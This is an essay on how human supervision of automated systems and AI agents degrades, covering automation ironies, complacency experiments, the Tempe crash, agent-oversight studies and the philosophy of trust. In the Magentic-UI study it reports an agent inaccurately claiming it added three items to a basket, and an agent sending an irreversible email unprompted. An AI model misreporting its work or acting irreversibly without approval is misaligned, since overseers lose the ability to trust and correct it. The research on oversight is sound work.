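Proposals to limit a machine's autonomy usually leave a person in charge, who is supposed to notice when the machine goes wrong and step in. The safety this adds depends on how well people do that job, which gets harder in several ways as the machine takes over more of the work.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes an irony, meaning a result opposite to what people expected, in industrial plants where operators run a continuous process from a control room. Designers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave the operators with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. This tends to include the hardest tasks, such as dealing with a fault that nobody foresaw.

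Operators lose practice when machines take over routine control. An experienced operator can raise the temperature of a process smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and then corrects too far. The expert's sense of timing fades without use, so after years of watching automatic controls he may handle the plant like a beginner. If the temperature then swings up and down, he may not be able to tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his adjustments. He normally takes over only when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job demands the most skill.

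An operator who takes over from an automated system needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over in an emergency must act before he has that feel. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

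For most of a shift, however, the operator only has to watch. Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She cited Norman Mackworth, whose volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and had to report an occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. Bainbridge called the task "impossible", which is an overstatement because the volunteers still saw most of the double steps.

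An alarm can monitor the machine in place of a person, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes try to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy numbers without taking them in.

The deeper difficulty, she argued, is that an operator has no sound basis for deciding which of a computer's decisions to accept if the company installed it because human judgement was not good enough. This is true of only some decisions, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A railway clerk who could never draw up an efficient timetable for 500 trains can still see that two of them are due on the same track at the same time.

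Bainbridge suggested several remedies. Operators could briefly run the plant by hand each shift or practise on a simulator, although a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Where stopping is cheap and simple, the plant should shut itself down. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that keeps a leaking tank full by pumping harder hides the leak until the pump can no longer keep up. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

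The paper is mainly an argument, supported by a few studies and examples, and it does not measure how quickly supervision gets worse as automation increases. Later researchers tried to measure this.

### Complacency and loss of situation awareness

This later research describes two ways human supervision can fail. People can lose situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A pilot has lost it if she believes the autopilot is holding her altitude when the plane is descending. People can also develop automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less carefully because it has worked well so far.

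Complacency is a common cause of lost awareness, but a diligent person can lose awareness too. Choosing each action requires thinking about the state of the system, whereas a person watching a machine choose can read every display without thinking through what the readings mean.

Checking a reliable machine less often is partly sensible, because people have limited attention and other tasks need it. It becomes complacency when a person checks less than the risk justifies, which can be hard to judge before something goes wrong.

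### Experiments on more and less automation

If more automation makes supervision worse, people should do better with a highly automated system while it works and worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the main evidence for it, a 2014 meta-analysis by three of them and Huiyang Li.

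The meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took on later stages of a task or did more of the work within a stage. A hospital system, for instance, might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and give it through a pump.

Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1, if an outcome always fell as automation rose, to +1, if it always rose.

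| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The first three results were statistically significant, and the fourth narrowly missed the usual threshold. On average, more automation helped while it worked but left people worse at taking over. The correlations measure how consistently performance followed the degree of automation, not how far it fell. A drop from 95% to 94% correct would produce the same ranking as a drop from 95% to 40%.

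The trade-off looked sharper in six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also chose or recommended an action. The correlations there were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The researchers concluded that designers who worry about breakdowns should keep people involved in choosing actions. This advice fits the explanation that choosing keeps people thinking about the system. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak support for a general rule.

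Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. They had only recently learned their tasks and had no professional skills to rely on, so their difficulties may be weak evidence of how a crew with years of training would perform.

### A disputed test in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same effect among professionals. Licensed crews carried out test procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room, both by hand and with software at three degrees of automation, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect would have lowered it. Their workload and their handling of the fault did not change as predicted either. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about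 applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when automation fails, but in the experiment a valve failed while the software that helped the crews kept working. The study also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show whether better routine performance came with worse performance in a failure. It measured situation awareness by asking operators how important various readings were, but an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

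The objection about the valve is the least convincing of these. Crews often have to deal with a fault in the plant while their software is working correctly, and automation could make this harder by drawing their attention away from the instruments. But every scenario involved a valve that stayed open, which also weakened the experiment because the crews probably expected something similar after the first one.

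A more important limitation is that only eight crews took part, so a real decline in performance could easily fail to show up. The crews' own ratings of how far automation had left them out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern, but people can misjudge their own performance.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion. After this exchange, the effect remains reasonably well supported among novices doing simple tasks but uncertain among trained crews. Wickens and colleagues themselves say it is an open issue whether the effect applies to complex real work. Accident reports show that professionals sometimes lose track of what their automation is doing, but not how often, because nobody investigates the uneventful days when they kept track of it.

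### What happens when the machine makes fewer errors

Worse supervision does not have to make the system less safe overall, because the machine may have improved by more than the supervision has worsened. Suppose a programmer reviews every change an AI agent makes to a company's software. The first version of the agent makes an error in 1 change in 100, and the programmer catches 90% of the errors. The next version makes an error in 1 change in 1,000, and the programmer, who now rarely finds anything wrong, catches only 30%. The number of errors the programmer misses still falls, from 10 to 7 per 10,000 changes.

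| | First version | Next version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 10,000 changes | 100 | 10 |
| Share the programmer catches | 90% | 30% |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 7 |
| Changes reviewed for each error caught | 111 | 3,333 |

The agent makes a tenth as many errors, but uncaught errors fall by only 30%, from 1 in 1,000 changes to 0.7 in 1,000. Someone who tested only the agent would expect them to fall by 90%.

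Fewer errors get through only if the machine's error rate falls by a larger factor than the supervisor's miss rate rises. In this example, errors fall tenfold while the miss rate rises sevenfold, from 10% to 70%. If the new version had made a fifth as many errors instead of a tenth, 14 would have got through, more than before.

The last row of the table helps explain why attention fades. The programmer used to find about one error in every 111 changes, and now has to read more than 3,000 to find one. The company may reasonably ask whether her time would be better spent elsewhere. If it also has the better agent write ten times as many changes, 70 errors will get through in the time it used to take for 10, even if she keeps up with the extra reading.

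The catch rate can fall without complacency. Perhaps 90 of the first version's 100 errors were obvious and 10 were subtle, and the programmer caught only the obvious ones. If the next version makes only 10 errors, all of them subtle, her catch rate falls from 90% to zero even though she reads just as carefully. This is a version of Bainbridge's point about leftover tasks. A low catch rate alone therefore doesn't show that a supervisor has stopped paying attention. An employer would need to know which errors she missed, because concentrating harder would not help her find errors she cannot recognise.

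### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and a test operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

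The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Fortune (2019) reported from the NTSB's findings that the software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times, and was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it failed to determine that she was walking in front of the car. It detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds beforehand, according to Smart Cities Dive. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, to avoid braking hard at false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

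The operator could have made up for all this. Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the NTSB's finding that she had looked away from the road for an extended period, towards where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the collision. It gave the probable cause as her failure to watch both the road and the automated system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

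The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency. The company could check on its operators by watching video from inside the cars, but seldom did. Streetsblog USA reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one five months before the crash. A second operator could have watched the road or noticed that the first was not watching it.

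The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB. This is less than the half-hour after which Bainbridge expected attention to fail, so her phone explains her inattention better than fatigue does. The car had driven the same route many times without harming anyone, which gave her little reason to put the phone down. An operator whose car steers itself gets no warning that she has looked at her phone for too long until the car meets something it cannot handle, whereas a driver who steers the car herself finds out within seconds.

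Uber later changed the software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This was the company's own estimate for a crash it had already studied. It does not show how the new software would perform in other unexpected situations, and Uber would still have needed an attentive operator to handle those.

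### How people supervise AI agents

People can supervise an AI agent by approving each action before the agent takes it, or by letting it work and interrupting if something looks wrong. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how often users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, do each. New users let the agent carry out every action without approval in about 20% of their sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

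Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary. The rise in interruptions is some evidence that users are not simply becoming complacent, since complacent users would be expected to interrupt less. But someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting, so the rise might only make up for checks that users no longer do. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work. The figures count interruptions, not errors caught, so they cannot show which group supervises better.

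*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice an agent's mistakes. The study used Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan, watch it work, take over the browser and approve actions that cannot be undone. They can also read a record of its steps, with screenshots.

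In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks to do at the same time. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, participants and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the agent recorded that it had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this, although the basket in the browser held only two.

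Participants found the record long and repetitive, especially when they came back to it after doing something else. In the second study, another 12 people used three kinds of summary to judge whether the agent's finished answers were correct. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary built around what the task required. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. But a sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct answer, because the agent can still misread a price at the last step.

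For the third study, the researchers built an interface that lists the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent made. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old interface. A study this small could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. But a design that saves time and raises confidence without helping people catch more errors could make supervision look better than it is, particularly to an employer who measures it by speed or by asking users how confident they are.

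Some of the mistakes were also hard to find in any record of the agent's actions. In most of the failed attempts at the appetizer task, the agent had not scrolled down to a section of recipes whose heading was visible on the page. A reviewer who checked every recipe on the agent's list would have found nothing wrong. To notice the missing recipes, she would have had to look at the website herself, which is much of the work she had given the agent.

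## When people trust autonomous machines, and when they trust them too much

How closely a supervisor checks a machine depends partly on how much she trusts it. Psychologists began to study trust in automation in the 1980s to learn why people rely on some machines they should doubt and reject others that would help them.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) describes several ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or rejecting it when it would help. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a job without considering how well people can work with the result.

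Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), give an example of misuse from the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

Abuse can lead to misuse or disuse. Suppose a hospital's managers set its heart monitors to sound an alarm at the slightest irregularity. Nurses who hear 200 false alarms in a shift will start to silence them. This disuse results from the managers' abuse of the monitors. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, extend the terms to robots and AI agents. Their definition of abuse includes using an agent in a setting that does not suit it.

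After an accident, it is easy to call reliance on a machine misuse. If a navigation system fails on one day in 10,000, an officer who relies on it will seem sensible on every other day. Whether he relies on it too much depends on what a failure would do and how much effort a check would take. Comparing the system's position with a second instrument on a ship takes a minute or two, so the crew's reliance is hard to defend even if the system had an excellent record.

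### What trust is based on

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable. They treat reliance as a behaviour that trust influences but does not determine, so people can stop using a machine without losing trust in it. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to switch it on. An office worker may trust a program but do a small job by hand because setting it up would take longer.

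In their account, people base trust on information about a machine's performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether people are using it as they intended. For example, a woman with diabetes may trust her automatic insulin pump because it has kept her blood sugar steady for six months (performance), because she understands how it calculates each dose (process), or because she believes its makers designed it for patients like her and care about their safety (purpose).

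Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. If the woman knows only that the pump has worked so far, one bad night may end her trust in it. If she also understands how it works, she may realise that the tube was blocked and keep using the pump.

Lee and See argue that trust matters most when a machine is too complex for its users to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation. Both conditions are common with autonomous machines. Few passengers can judge how a driverless car's software recognises a cyclist, so they have to go by the car's record and the company's reputation.

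In 2015, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir proposed another influential model, which sorts trust by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on the task, the risks and the person's state at the time, such as how busy she is. Learned trust comes from what she has heard about a machine and from using it. A man who distrusts gadgets may still run a robot vacuum cleaner in an empty flat, stop running it near his baby once she starts to crawl, and start again after it has avoided every toy on the floor for a month.

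Researchers had little direct evidence on how much the setting affects trust. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, observed that no single earlier study had compared trust across fields of use. Differences in trust between, say, pilots and shoppers might therefore reflect the people or the machines rather than the setting.

### How to measure calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do in the situation at hand. Overtrust exceeds the machine's abilities and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and can lead to disuse. Lee and See add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with differences in ability between machines. A warehouse manager has poor resolution if she trusts five robots almost equally when the best drops 1% of its parcels and the worst drops 30%,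 even if her trust is right on average. Specificity is how closely trust follows particular functions and moments. A driver with high specificity might trust her car's steering but not its parking, and trust its steering less in snow.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured how well 248 people calibrated their trust in an AI agent. The agent wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. Its plans for three of the six tasks had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent as it worked, some could do both and some could do neither. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and scored 1 for trusting a good plan or distrusting a flawed one, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could not intervene, with the share who trusted each plan calculated from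 the scores.

| Task | Agent's plan | Trusted the plan | Average calibration score | Got a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0.11 | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 0.21 | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 0.10 | 44% |
| Set alarms | Good | 94% | 0.94 | 95% |
| Book flights | Good | 87% | 0.87 | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 0.81 | 6% |

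On average, people trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the good ones, so they barely distinguished between them. Their mean score was 0.51, and someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored 0.50. The flawed plans looked reasonable. In the currency task, for example, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one out.

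Letting people edit the plans or supervise the work did not improve their calibration. Editing made the currency plan somewhat better, but it made all three good plans worse on average.

The last column shows a weakness in the score. In the credit card task, 79% of people trusted the plan and 78% got a correct result, so their trust was about right as a group, but the score counts almost all of them as wrong because the plan had a flaw. In the trip task, most people scored 1 for trusting a good plan, but the agent then usually chose an itinerary that did not fit the request. The score measures whether people can spot a flawed plan, which is not quite the same as whether they know what to expect from the agent. It might be better to ask people how likely the agent is to succeed and compare their answers with how often it does.

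The study by He and colleagues also tested how well people judged whether to trust the agent's finished work. Those who could not intervene scored 0.66, while someone who trusted everything would have scored 0.54. Finished work was therefore a little easier to judge than a plan, but people still accepted many wrong results.

People with a stronger general tendency to trust machines judged the finished work slightly worse (a rank correlation of −0.17). This conflicts with a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency noticed 53% of an automated system's failures and low scorers noticed 19%. A general tendency to trust machines does not seem to reliably predict whether someone will trust the wrong one.

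### What matters most across many studies

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, combined earlier studies to find out what influences trust in robots. Of the 29 studies they collected, 10 were suitable for an analysis of correlations and 11 for an analysis of experiments. The average correlation between trust and the measured factors was +0.26, so a typical factor accounted for about 7% of the variation in trust. The average effect in the experiments was larger, at 0.71 standard deviations. If trust scores follow a bell curve, about 76% of people in the condition that favoured trust would trust the robot more than the average person in the other condition.

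The robot's characteristics, above all its performance, influenced trust the most. The surroundings had a moderate influence, and there was little evidence that people's characteristics mattered. This supports the idea that people respond to how well a machine works. But the two averages cover many factors, so neither shows how much trust would rise if a robot became, say, twice as reliable.

There were so few studies that "little evidence" about people's characteristics may only mean that researchers had seldom looked for it. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people's general tendency to trust machines had a rank correlation of 0.70 with their trust in the agent. That is much higher than the 2011 average, but probably inflated because both measures came from the same questionnaire.

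A later review, *A meta analysis of vulnerability and trust in human robot interaction*, examined whether the effects depend on the kind of risk people take with a robot. It recommends that researchers focus on improving robots' performance when users are unsure how reliable the robot will be. The statistics give this advice limited support, because an analysis of each kind of vulnerability separately was significant but a comparison between the kinds was not. The results suggest that various factors raise trust where people are vulnerable, but do not show that any one kind of vulnerability matters more than another.

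### The evacuation experiment

If people's trust in a robot depends mostly on its performance, they should stop following one they have just watched fail. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, using artificial smoke and fire alarms. A robot first led each volunteer to a meeting room. For half of them, it went into the wrong room and circled there before finding the right one. While the volunteer was in the meeting room, smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. The robot then pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door the volunteer had come in through.

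All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. The researchers tried other kinds of failure in small follow-up tests. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that participants stopped following the robot only when it made mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some people went where it pointed, to a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

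The researchers suggested several explanations. The volunteers may have realised they were in no real danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Most were students, who may trust technology more than other people do. The robot also carried a sign identifying it as an emergency guide, so volunteers might have assumed that its designers had prepared it for a fire, regardless of how it behaved on the way to a meeting. In Lee and See's terms, its apparent purpose would then have affected their trust more than its performance did.

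The main result is also less alarming than it seems, because the robot pointed to a real exit. Following it was a mistake only because people could have left more safely the way they came in. The dark-room test is stronger evidence of overtrust, but far fewer people took part in it. No group had a person or an ordinary sign to guide it, so the experiment does not show whether people trust robots more than other guides or would follow anything that looks official in a smoky corridor.

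### What people say and what they do

The evacuation experiment recorded what people did, whereas most research on trust asks people how they feel. Israelsen and Ahmed cite a study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise users' reported trust, but their behaviour did not match it. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should try to calibrate how people use a machine, which an observer can measure, rather than what they say about it.

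Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to trust, since people may use a machine because their employer requires it or because they have no time to do the work themselves. This matters to a psychologist who wants to know why people rely on a machine, but an employer who wants to prevent accidents can ignore it, because only reliance, not trust itself, can cause an accident.

In one comparison, scores on two questionnaires that researchers use to measure trust in automation were only weakly related. Two experiments that use different questionnaires can therefore reach opposite conclusions about trust even if the same things happened in both.

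### What happens to trust when a machine gets more autonomy

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, varied an agent's autonomy. The agent wrote messages on behalf of each of 450 people in a simulated group chat, either a work meeting or a family discussion about a trip. Beforehand, each person gave the researchers real personal information, including things they would not want the others in the chat to know.

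One version of the agent asked for approval before it sent each message, and another sent every message without asking. A third asked for approval only when a separate program detected something sensitive. The researchers also varied whether the agent could see all of the person's information, only the part that was not sensitive, or none. This produced nine groups of about 50 people.

When the agent could see everything, people reported more trust in it if it asked only when a risk was detected than if it always asked (β = 0.49, the estimated difference in trust). For comparison, taking away all personal information from the agent that always asked raised trust by 0.97. Full autonomy made no significant difference compared with always asking, although a small difference could easily go undetected in groups of this size. Trust was therefore highest at the middle level of autonomy.

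Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how much control people felt they had. People whose agent asked for approval only when a risk was detected felt more in control than those who approved every message, even though they had fewer chances to intervene. Constant requests may be tiring, and users can take a rare request as a sign that something needs attention. The statistical analysis is consistent with this explanation. But people reported their sense of control and their trust in the same survey at the end, so trusting the agent more may also have made them feel more in control.

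The experiment also tested whether people noticed when the agent revealed something private. Among people whose agent could see everything, 68% noticed if it asked only when a risk was detected, 62% if it always asked and 58% if it never asked. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that selective requests help people supervise. But each group had only about 50 people, so the gap between 68% and 62% is about three people.

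Selective requests also depend on how well the agent detects risks. The detector in the experiment missed about one in six sensitive messages, and people who experienced a missed warning reported less trust. A detector that missed more would interrupt people less often. Users who didn't notice the leaks might then feel just as much in control and trust the agent more than they should.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied how trust in one agent changes from task to task. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, browse the web and send messages, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5 after each of five tasks. Trust averaged between 3.80 and 3.95 for finding a deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking a final assignment, but only 3.10 for writing and sending an email to a professor. The students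 also rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, and this averaged 4.65 for the email and at most 2.85 for the other tasks.

The researchers had considered the assignment check the highest-stakes task, since a student might hand in the wrong file. But the agent only recommended a file, and the student could look at it before submitting. Once the agent sent the email, nobody could take it back. All 20 students mentioned that it had gone out without a preview, and one objected despite having told the agent to send it. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but wishes it had asked before acting.

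The students also rated the agent's success lower on the email (3.70) than on any other task (4.30 or more), so some of the lost trust may reflect weaker work, though the strong wish for a preview is harder to explain by the quality of the writing alone. The email was also the only task in which the agent contacted another person, so it is impossible to tell from this study whether students were reacting to an action that couldn't be undone, to one that someone else would see, or to the prospect of writing to a professor in particular.

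Both studies suggest that people want an agent to check with them at important moments and otherwise work on its own. Both were also short and mostly artificial. Zhang's participants spent about 15 minutes in total, and the colleagues and relatives in the chat were software. The students had about 45 minutes, a test email account and made-up documents. Learned trust has little time to develop in such short sessions, and people may worry less about a leak or a badly worded email when they know it can't hurt them. People's preferences can shift over months of real use, which may be why experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users did.

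### Repairing trust after a failure

A machine that people use for long enough will eventually fail in front of them. In 2015 Robinette and two colleagues studied this in a computer-simulated evacuation with 319 participants. After a robot made a mistake, it apologised, promised to do better or gave people information that supported following it. Each of these could make people willing to follow it again, but only if the robot did so when it next asked for their trust, rather than immediately after the mistake.

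In the researchers' earlier on-screen tests, a single mistake caused a large loss of trust. But a year later, in a real building with artificial smoke, people followed the robot after it made a mistake, even though it did not apologize. Results from a screen may therefore be a poor guide to how people behave when a machine is in front of them and they have to decide quickly.

Trust can also recover without an apology. In *The more you know* (2019), Kraus measured trust repeatedly while people rode in a simulated automated car. Trust fell after a malfunction and returned as the car drove on without further errors. Trust did not fall among people who were clearly informed about the system beforehand. Repeated failures do more lasting damage. In a 2023 experiment, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had a robot co-worker fail several times and respond with an apology, a denial, an explanation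 or a promise. None of these fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy, and denials worked worst.

Whether designers should want trust to recover depends on whether anyone has fixed the fault. Suppose a car's software fails on one journey in 100. If the fault remains after a failure, the chance of ten good journeys in a row is still about 90%, so ten good journeys are very weak evidence that the fault has gone. A passenger who trusts the car again by then judges its reliability no more accurately than before, and a well-timed apology could restore her trust as much without any good journeys. An explanation helps her more if it names the conditions in which the car fails, because she can then trust it less in those conditions and as much as before in others.

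## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Psychologists who study trust in machines usually assume that a person can trust a robot or an autopilot. Many philosophers think people can only rely on a machine, and that anyone who claims to trust one has misunderstood either the machine or the word "trust". The dispute is partly about vocabulary, but it also affects what a buyer should check before giving a machine a task, and whom she should blame if the task goes wrong.

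### Baier on trust and betrayal

Much of the modern debate starts from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier observed that people can still rely on others they no longer trust. For example, after someone poisons food in the local shop, people may have no choice but to keep buying there. They may count on new security guards to scare other shoppers out of poisoning the food. They are then relying on the other shoppers' fear, rather than on their goodwill as before. In Baier's view, only reliance on goodwill is trust.

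She also pointed to a difference in how people may react to a failure. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. If he had promised to wake them, they could have complained that he broke his word.

*Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt, 2018) uses a shelf to explain the traditional distinction between relying on something and trusting it. We rely on a shelf to hold books, but it is odd to say that we trust it. If it collapses, its owner may feel that the carpenter let her down, but not that the shelf betrayed her.

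*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) applies the same test to robots and concludes that they can disappoint people but cannot betray them. It holds that betrayal always involves self-interest and an intention to harm. This is too strict, since a friend who gets drunk and tells your secret may betray you without meaning to harm you. But unlike a shelf, the friend knew that he owed you his silence.

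### Ryan's case against trusting AI

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the people and organisations behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that this is a mistake. It compares three accounts of trust. On all three, someone who trusts another person to do something is confident that the other person will do it, believes them competent to do it, and is vulnerable if they don't. The rational account requires nothing more. The affective account adds an expectation that the trusted person will act out of goodwill, and the normative account adds an expectation that they will honour a commitment.

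AI can meet the conditions of the rational account of trust, since a passenger can be confident in a driverless car, believe it competent and be vulnerable if it crashes. Ryan replies that this account describes only reliance. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal penalties. The women can predict his behaviour, so by the rational account they could trust him, but most people would say that they are relying on his fear rather than trusting him.

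Ryan argues that AI does not meet the other two accounts of trust because it cannot feel anything about the people who count on it and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. His premises are that trust involves an expectation of goodwill or commitment and that a machine is capable of neither.

### Trust without goodwill

According to Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, most philosophers have dropped Baier's emphasis on goodwill. One reason is that, as Onora O'Neill observed, a patient may trust a doctor because she is professional, without expecting any goodwill from her. Many philosophers replace goodwill with something similar. Katherine Hawley, for example, holds that trusting someone means believing they have made a commitment and relying on them to keep it. Her account covers trust in the doctor but not in the shelf, which has made no commitments.

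Nguyen makes a more radical proposal, that one form of trust consists of relying on something without stopping to question whether it will work. A man on a firm path trusts the ground in this way, thinking about other things as he walks. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, he still has to rely on the ground because he has nowhere else to put his feet, but he doesn't trust it and tests it before each step.

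A climber can trust a rope in the same way, and if it fails she feels something sharper than disappointment. Nguyen compares this to feeling betrayed by one's own shaking hands, because the climber has come to treat the rope as part of herself.

Other philosophers also think people can trust objects. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) describes a basic trust that people have in their senses, in objects and in their surroundings before they can form justified beliefs about any of them. She denies that this trust is reliance plus goodwill or commitment. In *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, Tallant argues that people really do trust ladders.

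Nguyen says his account describes one form of trust alongside the moral form, and he does not think anyone should blame a rope. Ryan could therefore accept the account and still say that nobody can trust a machine in the moral sense. But the account shows that "mere reliance" covers two different states. A programmer who reads every change an AI agent makes and one who has stopped reading them both rely on the agent. For safety, whether the programmer still reads the changes matters more than whether the agent could betray the programmer.

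Mariarosaria Taddeo's 2010 account of trust between software agents leaves out feelings. An agent estimates another's trustworthiness from how often it has succeeded at similar tasks. If the record is good enough, the agent delegates the work and saves the effort of supervising it. For example, a shop's purchasing program might stop checking deliveries from a supplier's program after 980 of 1,000 orders had arrived correctly. This kind of trust is easy to measure and program. Ryan would call it reliance, and it awkwardly implies that the sexist employer is trustworthy as long as he fears the law.

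### Whether a machine can have goodwill or commitments

In *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020), Hatherley agrees with Ryan that AI has no goodwill towards people and no motive to act in their interests. Mainz replies that medical AI could be trustworthy under at least one philosophical account of trust between agents. Whether medical AI can be trustworthy therefore depends largely on which account of trust one accepts.

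Firms are a harder case for Ryan than ropes or ladders. Baier includes firms and nations among the things people can trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Jones counted firms and government bodies as having wills of their own. But an airline has no feelings beyond those of its staff. If people can trust an airline, then either trust does not require the trusted party to have feelings, in which case Ryan loses one of his reasons for excluding AI, or trust in the airline is really trust in its staff, in which case trust in a machine might be trust in its makers. Ryan mentions both views of organisations and does not choose between them.

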